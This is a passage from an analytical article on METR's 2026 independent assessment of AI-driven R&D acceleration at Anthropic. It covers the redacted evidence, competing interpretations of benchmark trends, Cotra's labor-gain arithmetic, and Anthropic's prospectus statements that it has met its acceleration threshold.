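METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life."

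### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

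Anthropic said the details were redacted because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

The explanation is reasonable for a description of a new training method but less convincing for a summary ratio like 1.97, from which a competitor could learn little about how to build anything. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected its findings, so Anthropic couldn't hide that evidence was missing. But outsiders can check only the index, and METR's judgment also rests on evidence they can't see.

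There were smaller problems too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations beyond free access to models.

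The finding was awkward for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on September 12, halfway through METR's work, urging AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

### Why unreleased models changed the picture

Anthropic's public models had seemed to show a one-time jump. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old AECI line in April, and Mythos 5 was about the same distance above it in June. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a valid reading of the public data but argues that the newer unreleased models rule it out.

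The two explanations imply very different scores later in the year. The table compares a single jump in April with a pace that rose to 1.9 times the old rate at the start of October 2025. Both projections use an old rate of 13.6 points a year.

| Date | Points above the old line after a one-time jump | Points above the old line after an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
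| Early June 2026 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Early October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The two explanations predict almost the same score for April, so Mythos Preview fits both. Mythos 5's score in June fits the jump better, but the predictions for June differ by only 2.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about four points in that score. By October the predictions differ by more than six points, so models that Anthropic was using by then but hadn't made public could settle the question.

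Brinsa reports that with the newer unreleased models included, a lasting change in the trend looks more plausible than a one-time jump. According to Mowshowitz, adding these models raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent system card for a Haiku model.

The choice of dates also affects the estimated pace. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day it became available to most employees. Public models usually reach customers some weeks after staff get them. If an analyst dates public models by launch and unreleased ones by internal use, the newest models will appear too early and the recent line will be too steep. A six-week delay, like that of Mythos Preview, would move a model about 1.6 points further above the old line. That is too little to explain a six-point gap but enough to change the estimated ratio.

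The two explanations could also both be partly right. If Anthropic's scores jumped in April and also began rising faster, a line with one bend will count some of the jump as acceleration. A LessWrong user (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with both a jump and a faster slope. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview, to allow time for it to affect research, gave a slope 1.69 times the old one.

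This compromise explains why Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed close to the old line, which an acceleration since October 2025 would not explain by itself. The redrawn chart also shows later Opus models catching up quickly, at 34.8 points a year, which dprkay thinks may come partly from training them on Mythos's output.

dprkay's own guess is that the pace had recently reached about twice the old rate but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. METR's data may not be good enough to test anything that specific. The error bars are large, benchmark designers respond to new models, and labs respond to new benchmarks, so the index might produce straight lines even if the underlying progress doesn't follow them. METR itself noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

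Time horizons offer a partial check that doesn't depend on the index. The doubling time that Faisal reported from METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, implies a pace about 1.2 times the earlier one, well short of twice. But the update includes other labs' models and covers only public ones, so it leaves out the unreleased Claude models that provide the best evidence for an acceleration. It therefore can't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic.

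### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labor

Ajeya Cotra drew a more dramatic conclusion from the assessment. She works at METR but took no part in it and didn't see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be multiplying researchers' labor by much more than two, and perhaps by ten.

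Cotra argues that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. Suppose compute used to supply a third of progress and methods the other two-thirds. For the total pace to double, methods must supply five-thirds of the old total, which means improving 2.5 times as fast. If compute supplied half, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty.

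Second, research takes labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that the rate of new discoveries is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor.

Third, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labor. Cotra thinks that after several months, each researcher may need to do about ten days of work per day, which is a bigger gain than making the team ten times as large.

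The first two steps can be combined into one formula:

pace ratio = s + (1 − s) × √L

Here s is the share of earlier progress that came from growing compute, and L is the gain in labor. The formula can be used to compare the productivity claims, but it does not account for diminishing returns.

| Claim about labor | Gain (L) | Pace if s is one-half | Pace if s is one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's minimum, July | 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
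| Staff survey on Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Cotra's estimate, November | 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Staff polls, October | 12 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

This calculation supports Anthropic's April claim. Even if the survey was accurate, a fourfold gain in productivity would produce less than a doubling of progress.

The last row comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's criticism of the February survey applies even more strongly to emoji votes. Employees may also be thinking of tasks that AI does quickly and forgetting the days they spend waiting for a training run.

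The tenfold figure depends heavily on METR's least certain numbers. Suppose s is one-third. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI labor caused all of the increase, the formula gives a labor gain of 5.5. If AI labor caused 80% of the increase, the gain falls to about 3.4. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the two gains are 2.6 and 2.0. Diminishing returns would raise all of these, but Cotra's public argument doesn't include enough data to say by how much.

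The assumption that labor and compute matter equally is just as important. Under it, labor must rise 6.3-fold for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labor mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 3.7-fold rise would be enough. With an exponent of 0.3, labor would have to rise 21-fold, which would make it hard to believe that AI labor had caused the doubling.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons from the same evidence in the opposite direction. He takes a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labor as given and concludes that a shortage of compute for experiments can't limit progress as severely as some economists believe. The limit might still appear later, and some improvements in method may only work, or only be discoverable, at larger scales of training. He also notes that some of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example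 through reinforcement learning. To the extent that this happened, the acceleration needed less extra labor than Cotra's formula implies.

Cotra is still right that, under any plausible exponent, doubling progress through labor alone requires much more than doubling labor. But the figure of ten is one value in a range from about two to more than twenty, and the published evidence can't narrow that range much.

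### Who thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In the first prospectus for its stock market launch, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the November 2 version, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's published position was more cautious than its headline figure suggests. It thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed earlier, but its November assessment estimated the pace in October and left the policy decision to Anthropic.

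Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her case is strong if one accepts METR's central estimates. The pace had roughly doubled, AI plausibly accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR had ruled out faster growth in compute. The policy also requires the trend to indicate further acceleration, and Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. The analysis behind that finding is redacted.

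A stricter reading of the policy gives a different answer. One of its baselines is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old rate. Anthropic would be moving 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, which is short of a doubling. On this reading, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI alone to double it. The policy requires AI to explain only "a substantial part" of the doubling, which suggests that Anthropic didn't intend anything this strict, but the wording allows both readings.

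On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold." It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it hadn't relied on observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, whose newsletter article lists a bot as co-author, quotes these passages from the filings and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

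In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's direction. But a customer who read the card and an investor who read the prospectus would have come away with very different impressions of the company.

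Companies can be liable for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, so they tend to disclose possible problems early. Reporting rapid progress may also attract investors. The declaration is still riskier for Anthropic than a launch slogan, because it commits the company to measures that outsiders can ask about.

Declaring the threshold met based on expectations makes sense as a precaution. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, so waiting for them could mean acting too late. But the decision then rests on the evidence outsiders are least able to check, since forecasts for future models were among the things METR couldn't share. Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications, and that more reports would follow.
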